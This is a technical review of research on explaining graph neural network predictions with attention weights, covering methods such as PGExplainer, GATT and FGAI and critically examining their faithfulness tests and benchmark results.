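*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) kept the objective of GNNExplainer but replaced its separate search for each prediction with one small network trained on many predictions. This network, PGExplainer, takes the vectors the GNN computed for the two ends of an edge and outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. Once trained, it can explain new cases without another search, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

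Luo and colleagues averaged attention in the same way, again from a separately trained model, and added two graph classification datasets, BA-2motifs and MUTAG. In BA-2motifs, a graph's class depends on whether it contains a house or a five-node cycle. *MixupExplainer* (2023), a later paper on post-hoc explainers, lists attention at 0.667 on BA-2motifs and 0.765 on MUTAG. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists PGExplainer's published scores on the four older datasets, all above 0.9.

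Later tests gave the explainers lower scores. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey with its own experiments, found that PGExplainer did worse than originally reported. When *MixupExplainer* reran both methods in 2023, PGExplainer fell from 0.907 to 0.679 on Tree-Grid, and GNNExplainer from 0.875 to 0.379, which is worse than guessing. In that paper's results, averaged attention beats GNNExplainer on five of six datasets. But its attention scores on the four older datasets are again identical to those of 2019, so old results for one model are compared with new results for another. Neither the early ranking of attention below the explainers nor the later reversal is therefore good evidence of how the methods compare.

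### When the planted motif is the wrong answer

Agreement with the motif is a test of plausibility, although *DEGREE* and *MixupExplainer* both describe it as faithfulness. Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) note that the motifs in BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles are popular partly because people find them intuitive.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made the objection explicit in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. A model may solve the task without using the planted motif, or by using only part of it. A faithful explanation would then score badly because the test is flawed. They proposed three replacement benchmarks intended to avoid this mismatch.

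In Tree-Cycles, for example, most nodes in a cycle have exactly two neighbours, and at least one of those neighbours also has exactly two. No two adjacent nodes in the tree both have exactly two neighbours. A model can therefore recognise most cycle nodes by counting neighbours nearby, without using the far side of the cycle. An explanation that leaves out the far side would be faithful to such a model, but would score lower on the test because of the missing edges.

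Attention has another problem on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, because their nodes have no informative features. If all nodes start with the same vector, a standard GAT sends the same message along every edge. The weights in each neighbourhood sum to 1, so every node gets the same vector whatever the weights are, and this repeats in each later layer. Without extra information, such as each node's number of neighbours, the model would split attention evenly in every neighbourhood and could not distinguish a house from the base graph. On BA-Shapes, even splits would still give higher weights to edges in the motif, because nodes in a house have fewer neighbours than nodes in the denser base graph. An attention score above 0.5 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that the weights reflect anything the model has learned about houses.

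Researchers can also disagree about the correct explanation, as they did for MUTAG. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues pointed out that carbon rings are common in both classes and so do not separate them. They accepted only the two groups and counted a ring in GNNExplainer's output as a mistake.

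Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, chose tasks where a program can compute the correct answer, which removes this kind of disagreement. But the computed answer describes the task, and the model may have solved it differently. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, used a measure that needs no correct answers. They made small changes around a node and compared the model's predictions on the full neighbourhood with its predictions on the part that the explanation keeps. Across nine real datasets, randomly chosen edges did about as well as published explainers on this measure, and sometimes better. An explainer that beats attention at finding planted motifs is therefore not necessarily more faithful.

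### When learned attention finds the relevant nodes

Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, asked under what conditions attention learns to pick out the relevant parts of a graph. They studied attention over nodes, not over edges as in a GAT. A softmax over the whole graph gives each node a weight, and the model multiplies the node's vector by that weight and drops low-weight nodes before the next layer.

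The simplest task was to count the green nodes in a graph of red, green and blue ones, so the green nodes should get all the attention. The second was to count triangles, and the relevant nodes were those in triangles. The third was to recognise handwritten digits from graphs of image patches, and the relevant patches were those containing part of the digit.

Attention trained only on the task often failed to identify these nodes. In the colour task, its AUROC averaged between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the model, and varied widely between runs. When Knyazev and colleagues also trained the attention weights to match the correct attention, the AUROC rose above 0.99. The models could therefore represent the correct attention but usually did not learn it from the task alone.

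The main cause was the choice of initial attention parameters. In 100 runs of the colour task with random initial attention, the result depended on how close these parameters were to the ideal ones, and models that started far from the ideal never recovered. The training signal that reaches a node's vector is multiplied by the node's attention weight, so a relevant node that starts with a low weight contributes little to learning, and the rest of the network adapts to the wrong nodes.

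Poor attention did not always reduce accuracy on graphs like those in the training data. One model counted colours with 100% accuracy on such graphs but only 11% on larger ones. High accuracy on ordinary test data therefore does not guarantee that a model attends to the relevant nodes.

Knyazev and colleagues also measured node importance in models without attention, by deleting one node at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. These scores identified the green nodes with an AUROC of at least 0.99, but the AUROC was only about 0.72 for the digits and 0.77 to 0.79 for the triangles. The researchers then trained a new model's attention to match the scores, much as Cohen-Wang and colleagues later calibrated attention in language models against removals. The resulting attention had an AUROC of 0.999 for the green nodes, 0.965 for the digits and 0.88 for the triangles.

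The objection to planted answers applies here too. A model could count the green nodes by subtracting the red and blue ones from the total, and attention to the red and blue nodes would then be faithful. This is unlikely for the models without attention, because deleting a red or blue node evidently changed their predictions less than deleting a green one.

### SEM-GAT: masking what gets the most attention

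In *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023) tested attention by intervening on SEM-GAT, a model that estimates how a vehicle has moved between two consecutive laser scans. Each node is a point in one of the scans, labelled with the kind of object it belongs to, such as a pole or a car. Some edges link a point in the first scan to a possible match in the second. The last layer gives each possible match an attention weight, and a standard alignment calculation uses these weights to find the rotation and shift that best fit the matches.

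Here the attention weights affect the output more directly than in an ordinary GAT, because no further layers follow them. Even so, a large weight does not guarantee a large effect, since removing a match changes nothing if all the matches agree on the same movement.

Panagiotaki and colleagues averaged the attention for each kind of object in eleven recorded drives. Poles or sidewalks came first in every drive except one on a highway, where fences did. They then masked selected kinds of object in two ways, by removing the points from the input or by setting the attention weights of their matches to zero in the last layer. For each mask they measured two things. One was the shift in the distribution of attention, given by the Jensen–Shannon distance:

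JSD = √( ½ KL(before ‖ mean) + ½ KL(after ‖ mean) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and "mean" is the average of the two distributions. The other measure was the change in the model's error, calculated by adding the absolute changes in rotation error and position error. Because the changes are absolute, a mask that improves the estimate counts as much as one that harms it.

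When they masked one kind of object at a time, larger shifts in attention went with larger changes in error. They took this as proof that attention weights validly indicate importance. The evidence falls short of proof because they masked only the three highest-ranked kinds individually. The resulting changes in error differed by at most about 40% within a drive but about twentyfold between drives, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between drives. To show that attention separates important objects from unimportant ones, they would also have needed to mask low-ranked kinds one at a time.

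Removing the points of the top three kinds together changed the error more than removing three random kinds in eight of the nine drives where both gave a result. In two more drives, the model could not produce an estimate without the top three. This supports attention as a rough guide, but the groups were not matched for number of points. In one drive, the random group consisted of bicycles, traffic signs and less common vehicles, which probably cover far fewer points than sidewalks and fences. Panagiotaki and colleagues acknowledge that the number of removed points affects the results for larger groups.

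In four of the nine drives, removing all three top-ranked kinds changed the error less than removing any one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each kind has a fixed importance that attention measures. Zeroing the weights in the last layer could have been a cleaner test because it leaves the input intact. However, the published results for random kinds are almost identical to those for corner points in every drive. This looks like a copying error, and it means the test has no usable random comparison.

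## GATT: following attention along the paths to a prediction

Averaging attention gives each edge the same score for every node's prediction, and that score can include weights that have no effect on the node being explained. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a replacement called GATT, which combines the attention weights along the routes that information takes to one chosen node. They argue that graph attention networks are highly explainable when the weights are combined this way. They first released the work in 2024 as *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations of Message-Passing Neural Networks*.

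### The computation tree

A computation tree shows every route by which information reaches a target node, which is the tree's root. Below the root are the nodes whose messages the target receives in the last layer, including the target itself. Below each of those nodes are the nodes it receives messages from in the previous layer, and so on, with one level below the root for each layer of the network.

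Shin and colleagues use node 27 in a two-layer GAT with one head as an example. Node 27 receives messages from nodes 6, 40 and 75 and from itself, so these four nodes form the first level. The second level has 13 entries. Node 6 receives from 25, 46, 76 and itself, node 40 from 32, 53, 70 and itself, and node 75 only from itself. Node 27 is also on the first level, so its four senders appear again below it. Because edges in this graph run one way, node 27 does not appear below 6, 40 or 75.

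The edge from 40 to 27 therefore occurs twice. In the last layer, it carries node 40's updated vector to node 27. In the first layer, it carries node 40's original features to node 27, which passes them to itself in the last layer. The edge from 70 to 40 occurs only once, because node 70 is two steps away and its information takes both layers to reach node 27.

The number of repeats grows quickly with network depth. In a three-layer network whose edges run both ways, an edge from a neighbour into the target occurs three times plus once for each of the target's neighbours, or seven times if the target has four neighbours.

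### From the tree to a score

For each occurrence of an edge, GATT multiplies the edge's attention weight by all the weights on the rest of the path to the target. It then adds up the products. For an edge from j to i and a target v:

GATTᵥ(j → i) = Σ (product of the attention weights along the path)

The sum runs over all paths in the tree that start with the edge from j to i and end at v. In the example, the edge from 40 to 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer and 0.9 in the first. Node 27's weight on itself in the last layer is also 0.25, so

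GATT₂₇(40 → 27) = 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475

Averaging the attention weights would give this edge (0.25 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.575. The average treats the 0.9 as if all of it reached the prediction, although the last layer passes on only a quarter of it.

The difference is larger for distant edges. In the earlier averaging example, the edge from k to j had a weight of 0.1 in the first layer and 0.9 in the second, so its averaged attention was 0.5. GATT leaves out the 0.9 because the edge is on no path to i in the second layer. If the edge from j to i has a weight of 0.3 in that layer, the GATT value of the edge from k to j for i's prediction is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

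The GATT score of an edge is also the average number of times a random walk crosses it. The walk starts at the target and takes one step backwards per layer, from the last layer to the first. At each step it moves to one of the nodes that the current node receives from, chosen with probability equal to that layer's attention weight. In the example, the walk crosses from 27 to 40 on its first step with probability 0.25. It stays at 27 with probability 0.25 and then crosses on its second step with probability 0.9, so the score is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. Because the walk takes one step per layer, the scores of all edges, including each node's connection to itself, add up to the number of layers. A score of 0.475 in a two-layer network is therefore almost a quarter of the total.

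Building a separate tree for every node would repeat much of the work, so Shin and colleagues also give a matrix form. Write A(m) for the table of attention weights in layer m, with the weight that i gives to j in row i and column j. For a network with L layers,

GATTᵥ(j → i) = Σₘ [A(L) A(L−1) ⋯ A(m+1)]ᵥᵢ × [A(m)]ᵢⱼ

where m runs from 1 to L. The bracketed product is the total weight of all paths from i to v through the layers after m. For m = L there are no later layers, and the product is the identity matrix, so the last term counts only edges that lead straight into v. A computer can store these products once and then score each edge with a few multiplications. Scoring edges for 10,000 nodes took up to 58 times less time than with PGExplainer. GATT also has no settings to tune and involves no training or randomness, so the same model and node always give the same scores.

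### What the paths leave out

With a single layer, GATT reduces to the attention weight, so a neighbour with a weight of 0.7 and a message of zero still gets the highest score. In deeper networks, multiplying the attention weights along each path corrects for how much of a message gets through, but not for its content.

In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), He, Rafiey and colleagues derived a formula that explicitly includes the missing factor. They studied linear GNNs, which have no nonlinear functions between layers, and divided the output into contributions from each edge in each layer. Each contribution is the product of the sending node's vector, the transformation along the edge, and the effect of the receiving node's vector on the output through all later paths. If we apply the formula to a linear network with fixed attention weights, each contribution is one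 of GATT's terms multiplied by the message's effect on the output.

GATT therefore ranks contributions correctly in such a network if every message has the same effect. In practice the effects differ, and some are negative. GATT is never negative, so, like attention in text models, it cannot distinguish negative effects from positive ones.

### The faithfulness test

To test whether these omissions matter in trained networks, Shin and colleagues trained GATs and GATv2s with one attention head and two or three layers on seven datasets. Linked nodes tend to have the same label in Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Arxiv, but often have different labels in Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin.

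For each dataset, they picked 100 target nodes at random and scored every edge that affects each target. They then intervened on one edge at a time by setting its attention score, the number that goes into the softmax, to zero, which they call attention reduction. After the softmax recomputed the weights, they compared the new prediction with the original. They preferred this method to deleting the edge because deletion can create inputs unlike those the model was trained on. They didn't zero weights after the softmax because the weights would no longer add up to 1.

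They measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell and how much the entropy of the prediction rose. A faithful score should be higher for edges with larger effects, so they computed the Pearson correlation between the scores and each measure. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. They also recorded whether the predicted label changed and used AUROC to test whether the edges that changed it had higher scores than the rest.

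For two-layer networks, the correlations with the fall in confidence were:

| Dataset | GAT: GATT | GAT: averaged attention | GATv2: GATT | GATv2: averaged attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
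| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For GAT, the improvement is large on every dataset. It also holds with three layers, where GATT's correlations range from 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.05 to 0.31 for averaged attention. Because the measure is a fall in confidence rather than a change in either direction, the strong correlations suggest that high-scoring edges mostly supported the prediction. GATT cannot mark edges that oppose a prediction, but this did little harm here.

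### Where the improvement comes from

Shin and colleagues also tested two simplified versions of GATT. One adds up an edge's weights over all its occurrences in the tree but does not multiply them by the later weights on the path. The other keeps the multiplication but divides the total by the number of occurrences, so an edge gets no credit for occurring often. The correlations with the fall in confidence for GAT were:

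| Dataset and layers | GATT | No multiplication | Averaged over occurrences | Averaged attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

In two-layer networks, adding the weights without multiplying them gives most of the improvement. This version differs from averaged attention only in that it leaves out weights that cannot reach the target and gives more credit to edges that occur more than once. Multiplication matters more with three layers, where paths are longer and the later weights can shrink a message twice.

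The main experiments compare GATT only with averaged attention and random scores, so they do not separate the contribution of the learned weights from that of the graph's shape. Edges close to the target usually have larger effects, and any score that falls with distance will pick up some of that pattern. A node with two neighbours also tends to depend more on each of them than a node with fifty, which could produce a correlation across the 100 targets even if the scores ranked each node's own edges poorly. A useful comparison would be GATT computed with equal weights in every neighbourhood, the graph counterpart of Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test.

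### The drop for GATv2

The correlations for GATv2 are low on all seven datasets, ranging from 0.05 to 0.27 with two layers and reaching at most 0.17 with three. On Cora, a correlation of 0.85 means that GATT accounts for about 72% of the variation in the fall in confidence, while a correlation of 0.10 means it accounts for about 1%. GATT still usually does better than averaged attention, but not always better than random scores. For three-layer GATv2s on Wisconsin, its correlation with the rise in entropy was 0.02, compared with 0.06 for averaged attention and 0.04 for random scores.

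This is a serious limitation because GATv2's attention can be more informative about individual connections than GAT's, and Brody and colleagues found that GATv2 performed better across 12 benchmarks.

The results for changed labels look very different. With two layers, GATT's AUROCs were:

| Dataset | GAT | GATv2 | Random scores on GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Citeseer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
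| Pubmed | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Arxiv | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Cornell | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Texas | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Wisconsin | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A score can have a high AUROC and a correlation near zero because AUROC compares only two groups, the edges that change the label and those that do not. Suppose 5 of 1,000 edges change the label, and a score ranks them from 46th to 50th. The AUROC is 0.95, although 45 of the 50 highest-scoring edges leave the label unchanged. AUROC ignores the sizes of all the other effects, which largely determine the correlation.

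The AUROC of random scores suggests that very few edges changed the label in some of these tests. It would be close to 0.5 if many had, but it was 0.13 on Pubmed with a two-layer GATv2 and 0.76 on Citeseer with three layers. GATT's near-perfect AUROC of 0.997 on Pubmed may therefore depend on only a few edges. It is still evidence that GATT can find the rare edge whose attention score decides the label, but not that its scores measure the influence of edges in general.

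### What setting a score to zero does

The test has a flaw that affects both models. Zero is not a neutral attention score. The exponential of 0 is 1, so after the softmax the edge keeps a share of the attention that depends on the other scores. For a node that receives messages along two edges, setting the first score to zero has these effects:

| Attention scores | First edge's weight before | First edge's weight after |
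|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| −1 and 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0 and −4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The intervention weakens the edge only in the first row. In the second, it nearly doubles the edge's weight, so a helpful edge could raise the model's confidence even though the test is meant to reduce the edge's influence. In the third, the edge carries almost all the attention, and the intervention has no effect. A faithful explanation would give this edge a high score, which the test would count as a mistake.

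Adding the same number to every score in a neighbourhood can also change the result, even though it leaves the softmax weights and the prediction unchanged. For example, scores of 1 and 2 give the same weights as −2 and −1, but setting the first score to zero lowers the first edge's weight from 0.27 to 0.12 in the first case and raises it to 0.73 in the second. Two models with identical weights and predictions could therefore get different faithfulness results.

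This might explain part of the gap between GAT and GATv2. GAT applies LeakyReLU last, which shrinks negative scores, whereas GATv2's final scores can be strongly negative. Suppose a node has two incoming edges with raw scores of −5 and 0. In a GAT, LeakyReLU turns the −5 into −1, and setting that score to zero raises the edge's attention weight from 0.27 to 0.50. If a GATv2 gives the two edges final scores of −5 and 0, the same change raises the first edge's weight from 0.007 to 0.50. GATT would correctly give that edge a very low attribution, but the test could show a large effect.

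The high AUROCs count somewhat against this explanation, since strengthening unimportant edges should change some labels too. Most changes in GATv2's confidence may also have been tiny and a few large, in which case a Pearson correlation would depend heavily on the large ones. Or GATv2's attention may be less informative about its predictions. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how much each intervention changed the attention weight, and in which direction.

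Even when attention reduction works as intended, it measures only how sensitive a prediction is to an edge's attention score, and a prediction can depend on the edge's message without being sensitive to that score. For example, suppose a node has one neighbour, and the scores are 0.1 for the neighbour and 0 for the node itself. Zeroing the neighbour's score lowers its weight from 0.52 to 0.50. The message still arrives almost in full, so the prediction should hardly change, although deleting the edge might reverse it.

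The intervention also acts through the same paths along which GATT multiplies attention weights. If the test changes a first-layer weight on an edge into node i, the effect on the target is scaled by the weight that the target gives i, and GATT includes this same factor. The agreement reflects how the network actually passes information, but it makes the test more favourable to GATT than an intervention on the message or the edge itself would be.

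Deleting edges would be a useful second test. The concern about unfamiliar inputs is strong for a molecule cut down to two edges, but much weaker for a citation network with thousands, where nodes already have different numbers of neighbours and removing one citation barely changes the graph. Removing edges one at a time would still miss redundant evidence.

### Agreement with known answers

Shin and colleagues also checked whether GATT finds planted explanations, using BA-Shapes and Infection, one of the three datasets that Faber and colleagues designed after criticising the earlier tests. In Infection, a few nodes in a random graph are marked as infected, and the model must predict how far each node is from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the path from that infected node to the target node.

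*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists further problems that the new datasets were meant to avoid. A model may predict one class by default, without using that class's motif. A trivial method, such as picking the nearest edges, may find the right answer by chance. Or the model may perform too poorly for its explanations to match anything. Infection avoids several of these problems. When only one shortest path leads to an infected node, every edge on it is needed to compute the distance, and the nearest edges include many that lead elsewhere.

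Unlike the 2019 tests, this comparison used the same trained networks for all methods, each with three layers. The figures are AUROCs for identifying the edges in the known answer. Saliency and integrated gradients both use gradients, while GraphMask learns which edges it can drop in each layer. FastDnX explains a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
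|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Averaged attention | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| Saliency | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.523 | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.818 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.686 | 0.536 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.506 |

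GATT came first on Infection for both models and was close to the best on BA-Shapes. The improvement over averaged attention is again large. On Infection with GATv2, GATT gave a useful ranking, while averaged attention did slightly worse than guessing. Much of attention's poor record in earlier tests may therefore come from how researchers combined the weights. The order of the methods could still differ for other networks. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that the best method in their study changed between datasets and that methods that worked well for some architectures failed for others.

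The BA-Shapes result is weaker evidence than it looks, because trivial methods can also do well on such datasets. One is personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by a random walk that keeps returning to the target. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a benchmark study in which simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the older artificial datasets. GATT is a short random walk from the target. Even if the attention weights were equal in every neighbourhood, it would favour nearby edges, and for a node in a house many of those belong to the house. Shin and colleagues noticed that GATT strongly favours the closest edges even within the house, and connected this with the problem that Faber and colleagues had described.

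Infection is the better test, because the model has to use the infected nodes' features and the correct path is only one of many routes to the target. An AUROC of 0.998 is strong evidence that the GAT's attention weights contain information about the right path. But AUROC can overstate performance when the path has few edges and the surrounding graph has many. As in any test where the correct explanation is built into the data, the score is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the network solved the task by tracing the path.

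### Use beyond the original experiments

Most of these results come from networks with a single attention head. Shin and colleagues report that the pattern is the same with several heads and that the method also works for SuperGAT, another GNN with attention, and for graph classification. Given the GATv2 results, the most important gap is the lack of a systematic study of how different attention designs affect GATT, which they left to future work.

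No one seems to have published an independent replication or a detailed criticism of the experiments. In May 2026, *Ex-GraphRAG* reported a consensus against attention weights, but that consensus rests on studies that predate GATT. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* takes a related approach, combining attention across layers and heads to trace how information flows between nodes. It studies graph transformers, which can let every node attend to every other and which Shin and colleagues deliberately excluded.

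The GAtt scores should be fairly easy to reproduce, because the official release, *Source code for GAtt*, includes the method and demonstrations on Cora, BA-Shapes and Infection. Its description does not mention the attention-reduction test, so anyone investigating why GATv2 did so badly may have to rebuild that part.

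## Training attention to be stable or concentrated

GATT leaves the attention weights of a trained network unchanged and combines them in a better way. Two other studies changed the training to try to make the weights more explanatory. The goal in one was to keep attention the same when the graph is perturbed, and in the other to concentrate it on only a few neighbours.

### FGAI and its four properties

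Adding a few nodes and edges to a graph can change both a GAT's predictions and the edges it attends to most. Hu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) that such unstable attention cannot be a faithful explanation, and they propose a replacement called Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI).

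FGAI adapts *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for text. *SEAT* requires new attention weights to give nearly the same prediction as the ordinary ones, rank mostly the same words highest, and keep the prediction steady under added noise. FGAI also requires the top-ranked neighbours to remain top-ranked under noise.

Write w for a node's ordinary attention weights, w̃ for the replacement, and y(w) for the prediction that follows from w. V(w̃, w) is the share of the k largest weights that the two vectors have in common. If the top three neighbours are A, B and C in one and A, B and D in the other, V is 2/3. D measures the difference between two predictions. For every node, FGAI requires:

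1. V(w̃, w) ≥ β₁. The new weights mostly agree with the ordinary ones about the top neighbours.
2. V(w̃, w̃ + ρ) ≥ β₂ for all noise ρ of size up to R₁. Noise in the weights leaves the top neighbours mostly unchanged.
3. D(y(w̃), y(w)) ≤ α₁. The new weights give nearly the same prediction as the ordinary ones.
4. D(y(w̃), y(w̃ + δ)) ≤ α₂ for all noise δ of size up to R₂. Noise in the weights hardly changes the prediction.

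The third property is not redundant, because weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) rank the neighbours identically but can give very different predictions.

None of the four properties compares an edge's weight with that edge's effect. Under the first, ordinary attention counts as the correct measure of importance, so if a GAT gives its largest weight to a neighbour whose message is zero, FGAI must still rank that neighbour near the top.

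The fourth property can reduce faithfulness. Hu and colleagues describe its ideal case as α₂ = 0 with R₂ infinite, which means the prediction stays the same whatever the attention weights are. The weights cannot explain such a prediction because it does not depend on them. Jain and Wallace used this kind of insensitivity in 2019 as evidence against attention as an explanation. Tolerance of small noise is harmless, but the more strictly a model meets this property, the less its predictions depend on its attention weights.

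### The training objective

FGAI turns the four properties into one loss, averaged over nodes:

D(y(w̃), y(w)) + λ₁ L(w̃, w) + λ₂ max_δ D(y(w̃), y(w̃ + δ)) + λ₃ max_ρ L(w̃, w̃ + ρ)

The λs set the importance of each term. L replaces the overlap V, which gradient descent can't optimize because it changes in jumps. L sums the absolute differences between two weight vectors over the top k positions of one, then over the top k of the other, and divides the total by 2k.

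Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for the most damaging noise by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the noise in the direction that increases the damage and pulls it back whenever its size exceeds R. The second changes the attention weights to reduce the loss under that noise.

As written, the last term has no effect on training. The vectors w̃ and w̃ + ρ differ by ρ, so L depends only on how much of the noise falls on the top positions. Hu and colleagues measure the size of the noise by the sum of its absolute values, and the worst case puts all of it on the largest weight. The maximum is then R/k for any w̃, a constant that training cannot reduce.

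The paper's ablation on one dataset suggests that the two top-k terms did little for GAT, since dropping either one changed the measured stability of attention by only about 1%. But in the graph transformer, dropping one of them made attention about 28 times less stable.

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues also set k to roughly half of all the attention weights in the graph, although the definition concerns the top k neighbours of one node. Two halves chosen at random would overlap by about 50%, so this is a weak test of whether a node's most important neighbours stay the same.

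### Results under attack

Hu and colleagues tested GAT, GATv2 and a graph transformer on two Amazon product graphs, two co-author graphs and one citation graph (ogbn-arXiv). They compared FGAI with ordinary training, layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, and adversarial training, which trains the model on damaging inputs. They attacked the models by adding 20 nodes with random edges and choosing the new nodes' features to do as much damage as possible, which is much harsher than adding random noise.

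| F1 before → after the attack | Amazon-Photo | Amazon-CS | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Physics | ogbn-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, ordinary | 0.82 → 0.24 | 0.77 → 0.37 | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.07 |
| GAT, adversarial training | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.68 → 0.67 |
| GAT, FGAI | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
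| GATv2, ordinary | 0.80 → 0.37 | 0.74 → 0.38 | 0.90 → 0.66 | 0.94 → 0.72 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| GATv2, FGAI | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.92 | out of memory |
| Transformer, FGAI | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.94 → 0.94 | out of memory |

As a defence, FGAI protects GAT and GATv2 almost completely, and usually better than adversarial training does. The extra training time and memory are moderate on small graphs and greater on large ones. On ogbn-arXiv, training a GAT with FGAI took about 20 minutes instead of 2 and used four times the memory.

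To measure the stability of attention, Hu and colleagues computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weights before and after the attack, divided by the number of edges. For GAT on Amazon-Photo, FGAI reduced this divergence from 6.7 to 1.4 (in units of 10⁻⁷). On ogbn-arXiv, the divergence was almost the same for ordinary GAT (0.43) and FGAI (0.39), but ordinary GAT's F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.07 while FGAI's did not change. Attention could therefore be stable by this measure even when the predictions had changed.

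A useless model can also be very stable. GATv2 with layer normalisation had an F1 score of 0.07 on ogbn-arXiv both before and after the attack, and its predictions changed less than those of any other GATv2 on that dataset.

### Removing the most and the least attended edges

Hu and colleagues also tested whether attention identifies the edges that matter for predictions. They removed from 0 to 50% of edges in steps of 10%, once starting with the most attended and once with the least attended, and recorded what share of the originally correct predictions stayed correct. They then fitted a straight line to each set of results. If attention is informative, the share should fall steeply in the first case and slowly in the second. A steepness of 1.28 means that the share falls by about 13 percentage points for each further 10% of edges removed.

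On clean graphs, the steepness of the fall was:

| Ordinary / FGAI | Amazon-Photo | Amazon-CS | Coauthor-CS | Coauthor-Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, most attended removed | 1.28 / 1.21 | 1.04 / 1.03 | 1.31 / 1.14 | 1.19 / 0.79 |
| GAT, least attended removed | 0.38 / 0.26 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.33 / 0.09 |
| GATv2, most attended removed | 1.43 / 1.48 | 1.48 / 1.53 | 1.34 / 1.38 | 0.86 / 1.10 |
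| GATv2, least attended removed | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.29 |

Removing the most attended edges always lowered performance more than removing the least attended, but FGAI was no better than ordinary attention overall. Across 12 comparisons, including those with the transformer, removing the most attended edges lowered FGAI's performance more than ordinary attention's in 7, and removing the least attended edges lowered it less in 6. Hu and colleagues also describe the methods as similar on clean graphs, which they intended, since FGAI has to stay close to ordinary attention.

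The difference between the effects of removing the most and the least attended edges is weaker evidence than it seems. If the ranking covers the whole graph, as the description suggests, it partly reflects how many neighbours each node has, because every node divides the same total attention among its neighbours. Removing the most attended edges then cuts off nodes with few connections, while removing the least attended ones affects nodes that still have many others, so a network with equal weights in every neighbourhood could pass the test.

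After the attack on Amazon-Photo, removing the edges that ordinary GAT attended to least raised the share of correct predictions, with a slope of 1.06. Hu and colleagues call this a complete loss of interpretability. With FGAI the share fell, with a slope of -0.20 for the least attended edges and -1.15 for the most attended.

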